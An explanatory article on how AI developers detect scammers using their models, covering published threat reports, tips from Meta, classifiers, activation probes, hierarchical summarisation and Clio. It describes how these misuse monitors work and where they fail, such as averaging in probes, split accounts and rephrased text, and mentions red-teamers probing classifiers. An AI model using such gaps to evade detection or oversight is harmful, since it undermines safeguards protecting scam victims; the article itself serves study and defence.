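# How AI developers detect fraud on their platforms: account behaviour and message content

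## What a scam looks like to the company whose model helps write it

Providers are companies that run AI models and offer them to users. The best known are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Providers try to find and ban people who use their models to defraud others, and they describe some of the cases in published threat reports. The frauds include fake investment firms, fake dating services and job applications under false identities. Fraudsters are hard to catch mainly because most of what they ask a model to do is ordinary office work.

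Suppose a user asks ChatGPT to translate this invented message into Indonesian: "Sorry, wrong number! You seem kind, though. How is your day going?" The user could be a scammer who plans to text the translation to a thousand phones in Jakarta. The user could also be a professional translator working for a client, a novelist working on a character, or a man in Jakarta who has just received the English message from an unknown number and wants to read it. All four could send the same request, word for word, so a provider that has only that request and the model's reply cannot tell which of them sent it.

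In Fox News' *Scammers using AI meet their match as OpenAI, tech industry fight back*, Jack Stubbs, OpenAI's lead scams investigator, said the most common misuse the company sees from scammers is basic translation. He said they translate a victim's message and then get help with the next reply. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* puts translation in a "gray zone", together with modifying code and building websites, because the same prompt can be innocent or abusive depending on its context. OpenAI says it therefore looks for patterns of behaviour rather than judging isolated interactions.

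### The main frauds

Laws and usage policies define fraud in their own ways, but five types are enough to follow most of the published cases.

- In a **romance scam**, the fraudster builds an affectionate relationship under a false identity and then asks for money.
- In an **investment scam**, the fraudster poses as an adviser or a firm and persuades people to pay into a worthless or fictitious scheme. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes groups, probably in Cambodia and Nigeria, that built websites for fake firms and invented trading experts to promote them.
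- In a **task scam**, the fraudster promises pay for trivial tasks, and victims must pay in to reach their supposed earnings.
- In a **recovery scam**, the fraudster approaches people who have already lost money and offers to get it back for a fee. One group posed as law firms and as the FBI's complaint centre and charged a 15% "service fee" in advance, according to Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026).
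- In a **fraudulent job application**, someone seeks work under a false identity or with invented credentials, so the victim is an employer. The June edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) covers suspected cases among IT workers.

One group often runs several of these scams at once. The operation OpenAI named Date Bait advertised a fake dating service to Indonesian men, then led them through paid "missions", combining a romance scam with a task scam. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network, probably working around the Cambodian city of Poipet, that used dating personas to introduce cryptocurrency and gold investments. Other users in the network offered fake gambling bonuses, or posed as police and demanded fines. OpenAI describes the common sequence as the ping (first contact), the zing (stirring up enthusiasm or fear) and the sting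 (taking money or information).

A provider mostly sees scammers drafting the ping (the first contact) and the zing (the emotional hook). The scammers send the messages on WhatsApp or Telegram and the money moves elsewhere, so a provider may know little about the damage even after it catches a group. *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (Sophia, 2026) reports OpenAI's view that Date Bait likely defrauded hundreds of victims a month. According to the group's internal messages, it took in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this. OpenAI's estimate that the Poipet network had hundreds of targets also relies on what the scammers wrote to one another.

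### Five layers of evidence

A provider needs information beyond the exchange to tell the scammer from the translator, the novelist and the worried recipient. The table lists the information a provider may have, with invented details for the wrong-number message.

| Layer | What it consists of | What it might add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single exchange | One request and the model's reply | Nothing that separates the four people |
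| Account history | All the exchanges of one account, taken together | Thirty similar openers, then strangers' replies with requests for the next message |
| Account metadata | Data other than conversations, such as email address, payment method, network address and times of use | A day-old account with a random email address |
| Links between accounts | Signs that one person or group runs several accounts | Twelve more accounts on the same payment card |
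| Off-platform evidence | Websites, text messages, news reports, tips from other companies | A screenshot from someone who received the message |

Some single exchanges reveal more than others. One Cambodian group had ChatGPT translate an entire group chat from Chinese in a single block, in which an "investment expert" and several "investors" with differing levels of confidence talked about trading. This request is much odder than one for a wrong-number text, but a screenwriter might have made it too. The evidence from outside the platform was much harder to explain innocently. The group had sent one of its cold text messages to an OpenAI investigator, who then received the staged conversation on WhatsApp.

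*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a dating-app business in which a studio in China ran Claude behind thousands of invented profiles while advertising its service as fully human. The system prompt, the standing instructions a business gives a model before any user writes to it, read like ordinary role-play. Anthropic concluded that neither the deception nor the money-making was visible in any single exchange.

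An account's history can rule out some innocent explanations. Another Cambodian operation asked ChatGPT for detailed biographies of fake investment experts, then for social media messages in those characters' voices. The operators also pasted in messages they appeared to have received from targets and asked the model to continue the conversation in character. A novelist might make the first two requests but would be unlikely to make the third.

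Account metadata can raise suspicion before anyone reads the messages. The clearest example in Anthropic's report is in its chapter on biology, not fraud. An account had been created with a randomly generated email address shortly before it was used, and Anthropic traced its logins to proxies (relay computers that hide a user's location) shared with a banned "account farm". The account belonged to a reseller, an intermediary that passes other people's requests to the model, and served more than a dozen unrelated customers. Reselling also makes account history harder to interpret, since thirty conversations in one account may come from thirty people.

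Links between accounts matter most when a group divides its work among them. OpenAI banned Korean-language accounts that were helping to develop malicious software, and each appeared to keep to one technical job, such as configuring a private network or converting a browser extension. Any one of these accounts could easily have belonged to a developer with a narrow project. Investigators can see the full range of the work only by comparing the accounts, and they first need a reason to connect them.

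Evidence from outside the platform can give a company reason to investigate an account. The Poipet investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp. In a separate hacking case, the email address behind at least one ChatGPT account had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages, which try to trick people into giving up passwords or other access. Linking the account to those messages did not require reading any conversations. Such evidence often exists because, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes, malicious activity is seldom limited to one platform.

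### Behaviour against content

Investigators identify "patterns of behaviour" mostly by reading messages. The "Behavior" section in OpenAI's description of the Poipet network lists fake dating profiles, forged passports and legal notices, romantic conversations and promises of "risk-free" returns. OpenAI could have learned nearly all of that only from what users typed or what ChatGPT produced. The "Behavior" section for the Korean-language case combines metadata, which showed that many accounts were active in narrow windows of time, with a long list of users' requests.

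The phrase "behaviour against content" therefore mixes two contrasts, one between a single message and many messages, and the other between text and metadata. A provider can read the text of one request or of six months of requests, and it can check the network address of one login or the hours of use over the same six months. Someone who says that a fraud case rested on behaviour might mean any of these except the text of a single request.

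A system that compares many messages has to store and read them, which raises privacy questions that checking a payment card does not. OpenAI promises some business customers that it will not store their requests and replies after processing. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI запретит злоупотреблять беседами с ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI's automated safety tools judged each of these customers' messages separately, although bad intent often shows only across a series of linked requests. In August 2026 OpenAI was testing a system meant to find such patterns while keeping the text hidden from its staff, though the software apparently still has to process the content of the conversations.

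### Victims send the same words

Providers also receive scam text from the people scammers are trying to cheat. In an October 2025 report, OpenAI estimated that people were using ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers were using it for scams. In one example from the report, an OpenAI investigator pasted in a screenshot of a text from a fake TikTok recruiter, and ChatGPT correctly identified it as a scam.

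The ratio limits the accuracy of any tool that reacts to wording alone. If a filter flags every exchange containing typical scam text, and three such exchanges come from people checking a message for every one that comes from a scammer, at most one flag in four is correct. The others are false positives, meaning legitimate users wrongly marked as fraudulent. Translators and novelists would add to the errors, as would many other people, since writing of all kinds made up 21.4% of messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans in September 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026).

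This is a worst case for the filter, and it may overstate the problem for two reasons. First, many people who check a message also ask about it, and a tool that reads the whole request can use that question. OpenAI's September 2025 newsletter, *Scam-Spotting and Stopping*, advised readers to paste in the suspicious text and add "Does this look like a scam?" This wouldn't help with the man in Jakarta, who asked only for a translation. Second, many people do not paste anything. In a later OpenAI study, covered in Digital Trends' *People are asking AI for help to fight scams now*, 57.6% of users described the situation in their own words. If the other 42.4% supplied the original text or a screenshot, and that share also held in 2025, only about 1.3 of the three checks for every scam use would contain the scammer's own words. More than half of the flagged requests would still come from people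 seeking protection.

I would not lean on the ratio for more than this kind of rough reasoning.

OpenAI published the ratio without explaining its method, and the company's statements differ on what is being compared. The October report compares uses and qualifies the ratio with "up to". The newsletter compares people protecting themselves with attempts by scammers, and a recap of an OpenAI forum event compares interactions with attempts. The scammers' side of the ratio must also depend on how well OpenAI recognises scammers, so if it misses many, the true ratio is lower.

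The only newer figures are for scam checks. The newsletter put these at around 15 million messages a month. Digital Trends gives 131.4 million checks a week from an estimated 24.7 million users, and Stubbs was still citing about 25 million weekly users in November 2026, in News 5 Cleveland's *25 million people are asking ChatGPT this question every week*. On these figures, checks rose nearly forty times in a year, so OpenAI has probably changed what it counts as well as gained users. None of these sources gives a matching figure for scammers, and the October 2025 estimate is still the latest ratio.

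### Which cases providers publish

OpenAI began publishing threat reports in February 2024 and had reported more than 40 networks by October 2025, including some involved in hacking and covert political influence as well as scams. Anthropic published threat reports in March, August and November 2025 and in September 2026. Google was publishing them by mid-2025, when OpenAI welcomed recent reports from Google and Anthropic.

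These reports are the best public evidence on how providers detect fraud, but the companies choose what goes into them. Anthropic states that its 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel activity it had found. This selection favours elaborate operations, whereas OpenAI found that most scammers' interactions with ChatGPT were relatively simple tasks like translation. The reports are therefore unlikely to include a lone fraudster who translates wrong-number messages, even if a provider catches him.

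Nobody can work out a detection rate from published cases, because they include only the scammers the provider found, and a rate also requires an estimate of those it missed. The cases also don't show how many translators, novelists and people checking suspicious messages they had received were wrongly flagged, which is needed to judge the harm detection does to legitimate users.

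## How investigations begin

Investigators cannot read every account on a service like ChatGPT, so they need a reason to examine one. The reason might be a tip from another company, a public warning about a scam, an alert from the provider's own software, or a scam message that reaches an investigator's phone. This trigger may be quite different from the evidence that later convinces the provider that an account belongs to a scammer. The Poipet case is one of the few in which a provider has named the trigger and described much of the evidence.

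### The Poipet network

OpenAI published the case on July 31, 2026. It began investigating earlier that year after a lead from Meta's WhatsApp. OpenAI has not disclosed what the lead contained, how its staff matched it to ChatGPT accounts, how many accounts they banned, or how long the scammers had been using them.

OpenAI judged that the network was likely working in or around Poipet, in Banteay Meanchey province. The Hacker News also names Poipet, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI reveals how criminals used ChatGPT to run scams* (2026) puts the network in the coastal province of Preah Sihanouk. Both outlets were reporting OpenAI's findings, so OpenAI's own wording is more reliable.

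The network ran investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation scams at the same time. Its members used ChatGPT to forge images of passports, legal notices, stock-purchase confirmations and gambling screens for these scams, as well as a fake interface for trading cryptocurrency. A forged legal notice makes a demand for a fine look official, and a purchase confirmation can persuade an investor that the money bought something. The scammers also told targets to keep the conversations secret and to send screenshots of their transfers as proof of payment.

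Other conversations concerned the network's own workers. Users kept records of employees' debts, salary deductions, disciplinary fines and loan repayments. They translated discussions about work permits, overstayed visas and incentives for recruiting others. They made social media advertisements for "chatter" jobs in Poipet that promised flights, housing, meals and visas. According to The Hacker News, the advertisements targeted people in Bangladesh and India and offered a base salary of $800, plus $100 for full attendance.

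Such records are a possible sign of human trafficking, because criminal groups in the region are known to recruit people with promises of ordinary jobs and then use debt to keep them from leaving. Some users also wrote about apparent detention, escape attempts, and whether people forced to work in scams could face criminal charges. Some of the people behind the banned accounts may have been victims, but OpenAI says it cannot determine what happened to any particular person.

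The harm to targets is also uncertain. OpenAI's estimate of "hundreds of targets" refers to people the scammers may have contacted, not people known to have paid. Users mentioned individual victims losing thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify that either.

### The trigger and the proof

The Poipet case began with a tip, but nearly all the evidence in the published account comes from the conversations themselves rather than from off-platform sources.

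The trigger and the proof are easier to separate in OpenAI's *Task scam* (2025), where the investigation began with a tip from Meta. The accounts mostly translated short comments between Urdu and English, which many honest people do. Read in order, though, the comments followed a script:

1. A "recruiter" advertised remote work at rates such as $300 a day for a few hours.
2. A "mentor" trained each target to post 25 to 35 reviews a day, supposedly for luxury brands, while the earnings displayed in a training account climbed.
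3. The mentor demanded an "activation fee" before the target could withdraw the money, and suggested borrowing from friends or family if necessary.
4. If the target seemed to have paid, the mentor made excuses and often asked for more.

These users were writing as the mentor to several targets. A victim might also have pasted in parts of this text to get them translated, but would normally be dealing with only one mentor. OpenAI might never have noticed the translations without the tip, but it could not have learned from the tip how the users worked inside ChatGPT.

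Providers have good reason not to ban people on a tip alone, since tips can be mistaken or malicious. After WhatsApp banned a Cambodian scam operation's investment groups, the scammers told their targets that a competitor had falsely reported them. OpenAI treats this as an invented excuse, but a real competitor could easily make such a report.

A reliable tip can start a case and also help prove it. Suppose WhatsApp had reported a phone number for sending thousands of wrong-number messages, and the man in Jakarta had registered his account with that number. His request for a translation would then look much more suspicious, even though its wording was the same.

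### From a lead to a group of accounts

Companies rarely disclose what a tip contains, but the technical details they publish after a case give some idea of what they might pass to one another. For the dating-app business described earlier, Anthropic listed website domains, a network address and mobile app package names. A provider that received a similar list could search its login records for the address and its conversations for the domains.

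If the tip includes a scammer's message, investigators can look for the exchange in which the model wrote it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) shows that the company can match text this way, since it found comments on Facebook and X that a Cambodian romance scam had generated with ChatGPT. A search for identical text would have failed in an Iranian propaganda case from the same report, because the operator had apparently rephrased articles before publishing them. OpenAI used its own models to compare the meaning of the two versions and concluded that one was very likely a rewrite of the other. OpenAI does not say whether it used either method in the Poipet or Urdu-language cases.

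Investigators can widen the search beyond the first account by looking for details that recur in others. OpenAI's *Operation "Wrong Number"* (2025) describes a task scam in which the same supposed employers, including Hyesung Advertising and Lightning Shared Scooter Co, came up in many ChatGPT conversations. A search for those names would presumably also find people asking whether the scooter company was genuine. The scammers, by contrast, typically alternated between translating an incoming message into Chinese and translating a reply out of Chinese. An OpenAI investigator had received one of the group's text messages, but OpenAI does not say that this prompted the investigation. Such a message would at least give investigators exact wording to search for and a number to reply to.

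Public warnings can also give investigators names and websites. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes the recovery scam in which scammers posed as law firms and as the FBI's complaint centre. They invented at least six firms and sometimes used the same "attorney" at several of them, so an investigator could use one name to find several firms and then the accounts writing for each. The FBI and at least one impersonated law firm had issued alerts about the scam. OpenAI mentions these alerts when it discusses the harm done, but does not say whether they prompted its investigation. It also compared suspected North Korean job applicants with cases that Microsoft and Google had reported, without saying that those reports prompted that investigation.

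Software attaches an automated alert to an account or an exchange, so investigators don't have to match it to one themselves. They still have to find out whether the alert is right and who else is involved. Anthropic comes closest to describing a fraud case that began this way. Most of the dating-app accounts were tied to Chinese proxy networks, and Anthropic says its broader detection of account abuse often catches such accounts. However, it does not say how it first noticed the dating business.

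### How often companies name the trigger

The table covers nine of the fraud cases that OpenAI and Anthropic published between February 2025 and September 2026. Anthropic published the dating-app network case, and OpenAI published the other eight.

| Case | Published | Stated trigger | Main evidence described |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Romance-baiting scam | February 2025 | None | Translated chats, invented biographies, matching comments on social media |
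| Urdu-language task scam | February 2025 | Tip from Meta | Translated chats with targets |
| Deceptive job applications | February 2025 | None | Résumés, false references, cover stories |
| Wrong Number | June 2025 | None | Translated chats, recurring company names |
| Investment and other scams from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria | October 2025 | None | Invented experts, scripts, messages pasted in from targets |
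| Date Bait | February 2026 | None | Sales scripts, reports on each victim |
| Fake law firms | February 2026 | None | Messages written as lawyers, forged bar cards, websites |
| Poipet network | July 2026 | Lead from WhatsApp | Chats, forged documents, staff records |
| Dating-app network | September 2026 | None | System prompt, developer documents, thousands of AI personas |

OpenAI says what prompted its investigation in only two of the nine fraud cases, and both times it was a tip from Meta or its subsidiary. It also names the trigger in some cases outside fraud. Meta gave it a lead on a likely Russian influence operation in Africa, and an unnamed industry partner tipped it off about accounts potentially linked to North Korean hackers.

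All of these triggers are tips, but that may reflect what companies are willing to publish. OpenAI risks little by crediting a partner, but describing its automated alerts could help scammers avoid them. The table therefore doesn't show how often tips start fraud cases, and the other seven investigations could have begun in any of the ways described above.

The evidence column is more informative. In nearly every row, the provider describes text that users entered or the model wrote, though material from outside the platform often helped interpret it.

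### What OpenAI and Meta can each see

OpenAI also shares information with Meta. Meta's *Cracking Down on Organized Crime Behind Scam Centers* (2024) says that Meta began investigating a newly established compound in Cambodia after OpenAI shared its findings. OpenAI had banned the accounts behind the romance-baiting scam in the table, which targeted men in Japanese, Chinese and English.

OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) describes scammers who gave ChatGPT a fake woman's name, education, job and hobbies, and usually added that she dabbled in online investment. Sometimes they asked for replies in a flirty tone. They also used ChatGPT to translate messages to and from their targets, so OpenAI could follow many conversations from small talk to a request for money. Some ended with the target calling out the scam. But OpenAI could only partly see where the scammers sent the messages, and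 it could not see whether anyone paid. Meta runs some of the services where the fake women had profiles, and could investigate those profiles.

OpenAI argues that its position gives it an advantage, because the same people often use a model for several parts of an operation. The staff records from Poipet are a good example. A target chatting with a fake girlfriend on WhatsApp would not see the fines that the employer charged the worker playing her.

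Scam centres often move people between services so that each service has only a limited view of the scam, according to Meta's *New WhatsApp Tools and Tips to Beat Messaging Scams* (2025). It describes a Cambodian scam that WhatsApp, Meta and OpenAI disrupted together. The scammers used ChatGPT to write a text message with a link to WhatsApp, then quickly moved targets to Telegram. They gave targets the task of liking TikTok videos, then asked them for a deposit into a cryptocurrency account. Counting the text-message network and the cryptocurrency service, the scam used six services, and OpenAI and Meta ran only two of them.

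### Should OpenAI have needed the tip?

A reader called Zsolt, commenting on Bruce Schneier's blog post about the Poipet case, *LLM-Based Social Engineering Scams* (2026), asked why OpenAI needed WhatsApp to alert it. The question is fair because the network did much of its work inside ChatGPT, and scam centres can be heavy users. In Insurance Journal's *ChatGPT Was Used 'to Help Scammers Do Their Thing'* (2025), Okindo, a former worker at an Asian fraud compound, called ChatGPT the AI tool that scammers used most. His bosses expected him to persuade at least two estate agents a day to deposit money into fictitious investments. OpenAI told the outlet that its model refuses requests that break its anti-fraud rules and that its investigators watch for abuse.

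AI developers depend on outside information partly because the victim and the payment are usually on other platforms. A person who has lost money may complain to WhatsApp or a bank, but has no reason to contact OpenAI and may not know that the scammer used ChatGPT. Companies closer to the victims depend on outside information too. Meta used information from law enforcement to disable more than 150,000 accounts connected with scam centres, in an operation in which Thai police arrested 21 people (Meta, 2026).

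This explains why OpenAI could not confirm the losses, but it is a weaker explanation of why OpenAI needed help finding the accounts. Translated small talk is ambiguous, but the Poipet users also produced forged passports, fake police notices and records of workers' fines, all of which passed through OpenAI's own systems. A company that relies on tips can also find scammers itself. Meta says WhatsApp banned over 6.8 million accounts linked to scam centres in the first half of 2025, and that it caught accounts before the centres could use them.

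OpenAI's monitoring may have picked up signs of the network before WhatsApp's lead arrived. Its software may have flagged some of the accounts without anyone connecting them, or investigators may have had suspicions that the lead confirmed. To judge how well the monitoring worked, outsiders would need to know when the scammers first used ChatGPT for fraud, when the lead arrived, and whether OpenAI had flagged any of the accounts in between.

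## How automated screening reads conversations and accounts

Whether OpenAI's software could have caught the Poipet network without WhatsApp's lead depends on what such software examines. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each described parts of their screening, but mostly in research on hacking and weapons, so how well the same tools work on fraud largely has to be inferred.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
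| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier | A request and the model's reply | A verdict on one kind of harm |
| Probe | The model's internal activity as it processes the text | A score |
| Hierarchical summarisation | Many exchanges, usually from one account | A report on the account, with a harm rating |
| Clio | Conversations from many accounts | Groups of similar conversations, with titles |
| Human review | Suspicious reports or groups, and the conversations behind them | A warning, a ban or no action |

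Classifiers and probes can run while the model is still answering. Summarising, grouping and human review happen later, and only for some exchanges.

### Classifiers

A classifier sorts exchanges into categories, such as likely fraud or not. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes its classifiers as Claude models instructed or specially trained to detect particular violations. Several can run at once, each detecting a different kind of harm. If one detects a possible attempt to generate spam, Anthropic can add instructions to the system prompt to steer Claude's reply. In a narrow set of cases, Anthropic stops the reply. A pattern of violations can lead to a warning or a ban.

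An earlier version of Anthropic's weapons screening used one classifier for the request and another for the reply. Because the second classifier checked the reply without the request, some harmful replies passed as harmless. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore tested an "exchange classifier", which checks the reply in the context of the request, in batches as the model writes it. People trying to defeat the new safeguards found serious weaknesses less than half as often per attempt as with the older system.

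Reading both the request and the response does not help detect the wrong-number message, because the request and its Indonesian translation look equally harmless. Training a classifier to detect it is also difficult. Anthropic trains its weapons classifiers on artificial examples generated from written rules, such as the rule that Claude should help with college chemistry homework. A classifier can often apply such a rule by reading the request. A rule against translating for scammers is much harder to apply from the text alone, though a rule against forging police notices, as in the Poipet case, would be easier.

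Anthropic has found mistakes in its own classifiers that are relevant to fraud detection. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) compared the classifiers' decisions with a Claude model's ratings, from 1 to 5, of how concerning conversations seemed. If those ratings are correct, the classifiers often wrongly flagged people who wanted help with résumés and job applications, perhaps because these documents contain so much personal information. The classifiers also often missed translations of sexually explicit text, which Anthropic's rules prohibited.

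A classifier that flags résumés in general would catch some fraudulent job applicants, who also ask for résumé help, along with many honest ones. The missed translations were not scams, but they suggest that a classifier may be less likely to flag translating a text than writing it, which matters because scammers mostly want translation. Anthropic may well have corrected both problems since 2024.

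### Probes

Checking every exchange with a second language model could double the cost of running the service if the second model is as capable as the first. A probe is a much cheaper filter because it uses numbers, called activations, that the first model has to calculate anyway. The model produces a long list of these numbers for each token (a word or part of a word) it processes. The probe is a small program trained to recognise patterns in them, using examples labelled harmful or harmless.

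The simplest kind gives each activation a learned weight, adds up the results for each token and averages them over the whole text:

score = σ(b + (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the activations for the n tokens, w is the set of weights, b is a learned constant, and σ converts the result into a score between 0 and 1. The provider can step in if the score is above a chosen threshold.

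A short harmful passage can disappear in the average when the text is long. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, reduced this problem with probes that respond to the highest-scoring tokens or short stretches of text. The team, at Google DeepMind, tested them on requests for help with hacking. It also combined a probe with a language model:

- If the probe's score was very low, the request passed.
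- If the score was very high, the system flagged the request.
- If the score was in between, a Gemini model decided.

The Gemini model had to check only about 8% of requests, and the probe and model together had a lower error rate than either alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. Google has since deployed probes in Gemini to detect misuse for hacking.

Anthropic uses a similar sequence to detect hacking. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a probe that screens all traffic and passes anything it flags as cyber-related to a trained classifier. Their combined results determine whether the conversation is blocked. If it is, Claude Opus 4.8 answers in place of Fable on most interfaces.

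Probes cannot solve the wrong-number problem either, because identical requests in new conversations produce identical activations and so get the same score. Hacking poses a somewhat similar problem, since attackers' requests closely resemble those of people defending their own systems. Kramár and colleagues see their probes as a complement to methods that look at the user as a whole.

### Summaries of summaries

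In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer by clicking and typing. A user who asks Claude to click a button may be testing a website, or may be running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (2025), describe a method for telling the two apart:

1. A language model condenses each exchange, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, into a few hundred. The summary records what the user seemed to want, any effects in the real world, and details such as the languages used.
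2. The model then receives hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report breaks down the types of use, discusses possible harms and cites representative exchanges.
3. The model rates the potential harm, following guidelines with examples for each level. Anthropic uses the ratings to decide which reports people should review.
4. A reviewer reads the report. If it suggests a violation, the reviewer checks the cited exchanges and a random sample of the user's other requests.

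The random sample is a useful precaution because the model selected the citations and might have picked three odd exchanges out of three hundred. The model also flags harmful activity that the guidelines don't describe, such as, in one case, attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives.

An account report could bring together the wrong-number scammer's openers, but if the scammer spread the work over thirty accounts, each report would contain little. The first round of summaries could also omit the important detail. For example, "The user translated a friendly message into Indonesian" would be accurate but leave out the wrong-number pretext.

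Anthropic's staff compared a sample of first-round summaries with the original exchanges. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to assess harm. These figures are for computer use, where Claude's actions are probably easier to describe than the purpose of a flirtatious message.

Sumers and colleagues also compared the harm ratings for whole accounts with reviewers' decisions, which is closer to what a fraud investigator would want to know. They call the account reports highly reliable but give no figures. Reviewers read the underlying exchanges only when a report already suggested a violation, so the process was better at finding false alarms than missed cases.

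Extra context can clear people as well as incriminate them. When Anthropic tested a classifier for nuclear weapons risks, it flagged some conversations about current events. Hierarchical summarisation, applied to several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. It might also clear a scam victim who pastes in the scammer's messages over several days and asks more and more anxiously whether they are real.

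### Clio

Hierarchical summarisation usually examines one account in depth. Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", looks for similarities across many accounts. Tamkin and colleagues describe how it works:

1. **Extract features.** Clio records several features of each conversation, such as its language, its length and the task the user wanted done. Ordinary software can count the messages, while a language model describes the task.
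2. **Group by similarity.** Clio turns each task description into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It then sorts the embeddings with a standard method called k-means. The method starts with a chosen number of centre points, assigns each conversation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups settle.
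3. **Describe the groups.** A language model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and a summary. Clio then arranges thousands of small groups under broader headings.
4. **Review.** Analysts browse the groups on a map or in a list, and can highlight those that are growing quickly or have high classifier scores. If a group looks suspicious, authorised staff can read conversations that have been flagged.

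A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, or a twentieth of a cent per conversation.

For general research, Clio leaves out private details and discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations. In safety investigations, Anthropic drops the minimum group size, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Anthropic could not ban anyone for a scam without tracing it to their account.

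The paper's best example of fraud detection is a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together, and banned them. The accounts were automated and used the free version of Claude to produce search-engine spam.

In another case, many accounts used the same complicated prompt to get Claude to engage in sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic says it does not generally ban a user for one explicit conversation, but it banned these accounts because they were coordinated.

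Clio found these accounts by comparing the meaning of their conversations, so the suspicious "behaviour" was again a pattern in content. Many scams are harder to group this way than spam. It is unusual for hundreds of accounts to ask for keywords on one topic, but so many people translate friendly messages that Clio might well put the wrong-number scammer in a large group with translators and people chatting to relatives abroad.

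Clio's best-known accuracy figure, 94%, is how often it put conversations under the right broad heading in a test. Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics for the test. Random guessing would have been right 5% of the time. The test did not measure how well Clio finds misuse, such as how many spam networks it misses.

The paper also notes that Clio cannot establish what a user intends and is poor at finding rare behaviour, so a lone fraudster with an unusual method would probably escape it. It does not cover some customers, including trusted organisations whose agreements prevent Anthropic from retaining their data. Anthropic does not automatically ban accounts for falling into a suspicious group, since innocent users may be in it too.

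By August 2025 Anthropic was using Clio to measure how people use Claude and to help design safeguards, and hierarchical summarisation to monitor computer use and potentially harmful hacking. The computer use monitoring covers fraud to some extent, because Anthropic considered the risk of unauthorised automation on banking platforms when designing it. Anthropic's August overview does not mention using hierarchical summarisation on romance or investment scammers who only chat.

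The same overview describes investigators comparing sudden spikes in an account's activity with typical use and checking Anthropic's records against outside reports. These methods require less reading, but someone has to decide what use is typical.

### A study of 832 banned accounts

Anthropic's largest published comparison of misuse accounts covers hacking rather than fraud, but it is useful here because it analyses misuse account by account. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts, but the researchers do not say how many each found. They chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, so the sample probably under-represents people who did little before Anthropic banned them.

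They summarised each account's activity, extracted the hacking methods from the summary, and matched these to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques. They then scored each account from 0 to 100, combining the threat the user posed, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or possible impact.

They added these components instead of multiplying them. Multiplying would give a score of zero to an account that had built working malware if nobody had found a victim. Fraud investigators face the same difficulty because they can often see the scripts but not the payments.

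The strongest marker of a high-risk account was "lateral movement", using one compromised computer to reach others on the same network. Only 54 of the 832 accounts used Claude for this, and their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Writing malicious software was much more common (560 accounts), so it was less useful for identifying the most dangerous users.

Several traits that investigators traditionally rely on turned out to be weak guides to risk. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the user's technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, and the number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27 with the score. Whether people used the chat interface, the API or a coding tool also made little difference. One espionage group used 30 techniques and received the maximum score of 100, while several low-risk accounts used more than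 30. The group stood out because it had built a system in which Claude carried out many stages of an attack with little human help.

The link between lateral movement and risk probably comes partly from how the score is calculated, because Anthropic gives high weights to the most harmful activities, including lateral movement. The study also has no comparison group of legitimate security testers, who may do much of the same work with permission. The study can help Anthropic rank attackers by risk, but it cannot show how reliably these behaviours distinguish attackers from everyone else.

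Targeted phishing, one of the techniques closest to fraud, was about as common among the highest-risk accounts as among the lowest-risk ones, so it does little to distinguish them. Some rare activities may reveal fraud, such as getting help to press a hesitant target for money, but Guru and colleagues did not study them.

### What OpenAI and Google disclose

OpenAI also combines warning signs from several conversations, using a safeguard that its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls "safety context". OpenAI tested it on conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message revealed the user's intent. Wrong-number scams are also hard to detect from a single message, but the safeguard might not work as well on them, because a person planning violence may gradually reveal distress or anger, while a scammer can translate messages for months without saying anything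 personal.

The card also describes a way to respond to suspicion without banning the user. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of risky requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. This could limit the harm to users flagged by mistake, although they might never find out why the model had become less helpful.

OpenAI reports that Astra also responds more safely than its predecessor to requests to commit fraud when it is acting as an agent, which means carrying out tasks as well as answering questions. This result describes the model's own behaviour. A model that refuses openly fraudulent requests may still translate a scammer's small talk, and its refusals don't show which accounts are linked.

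Google DeepMind's research on probes describes the detection method in more detail, but covers only hacking. Kramár and colleagues studied what users send to Gemini and left the model's replies for future work. When they set the threshold for flagging a request, they gave the most weight to avoiding false alarms on ordinary requests. A fraud team would face the same choice, because a stricter threshold would catch more scammers but also wrongly flag more translators.

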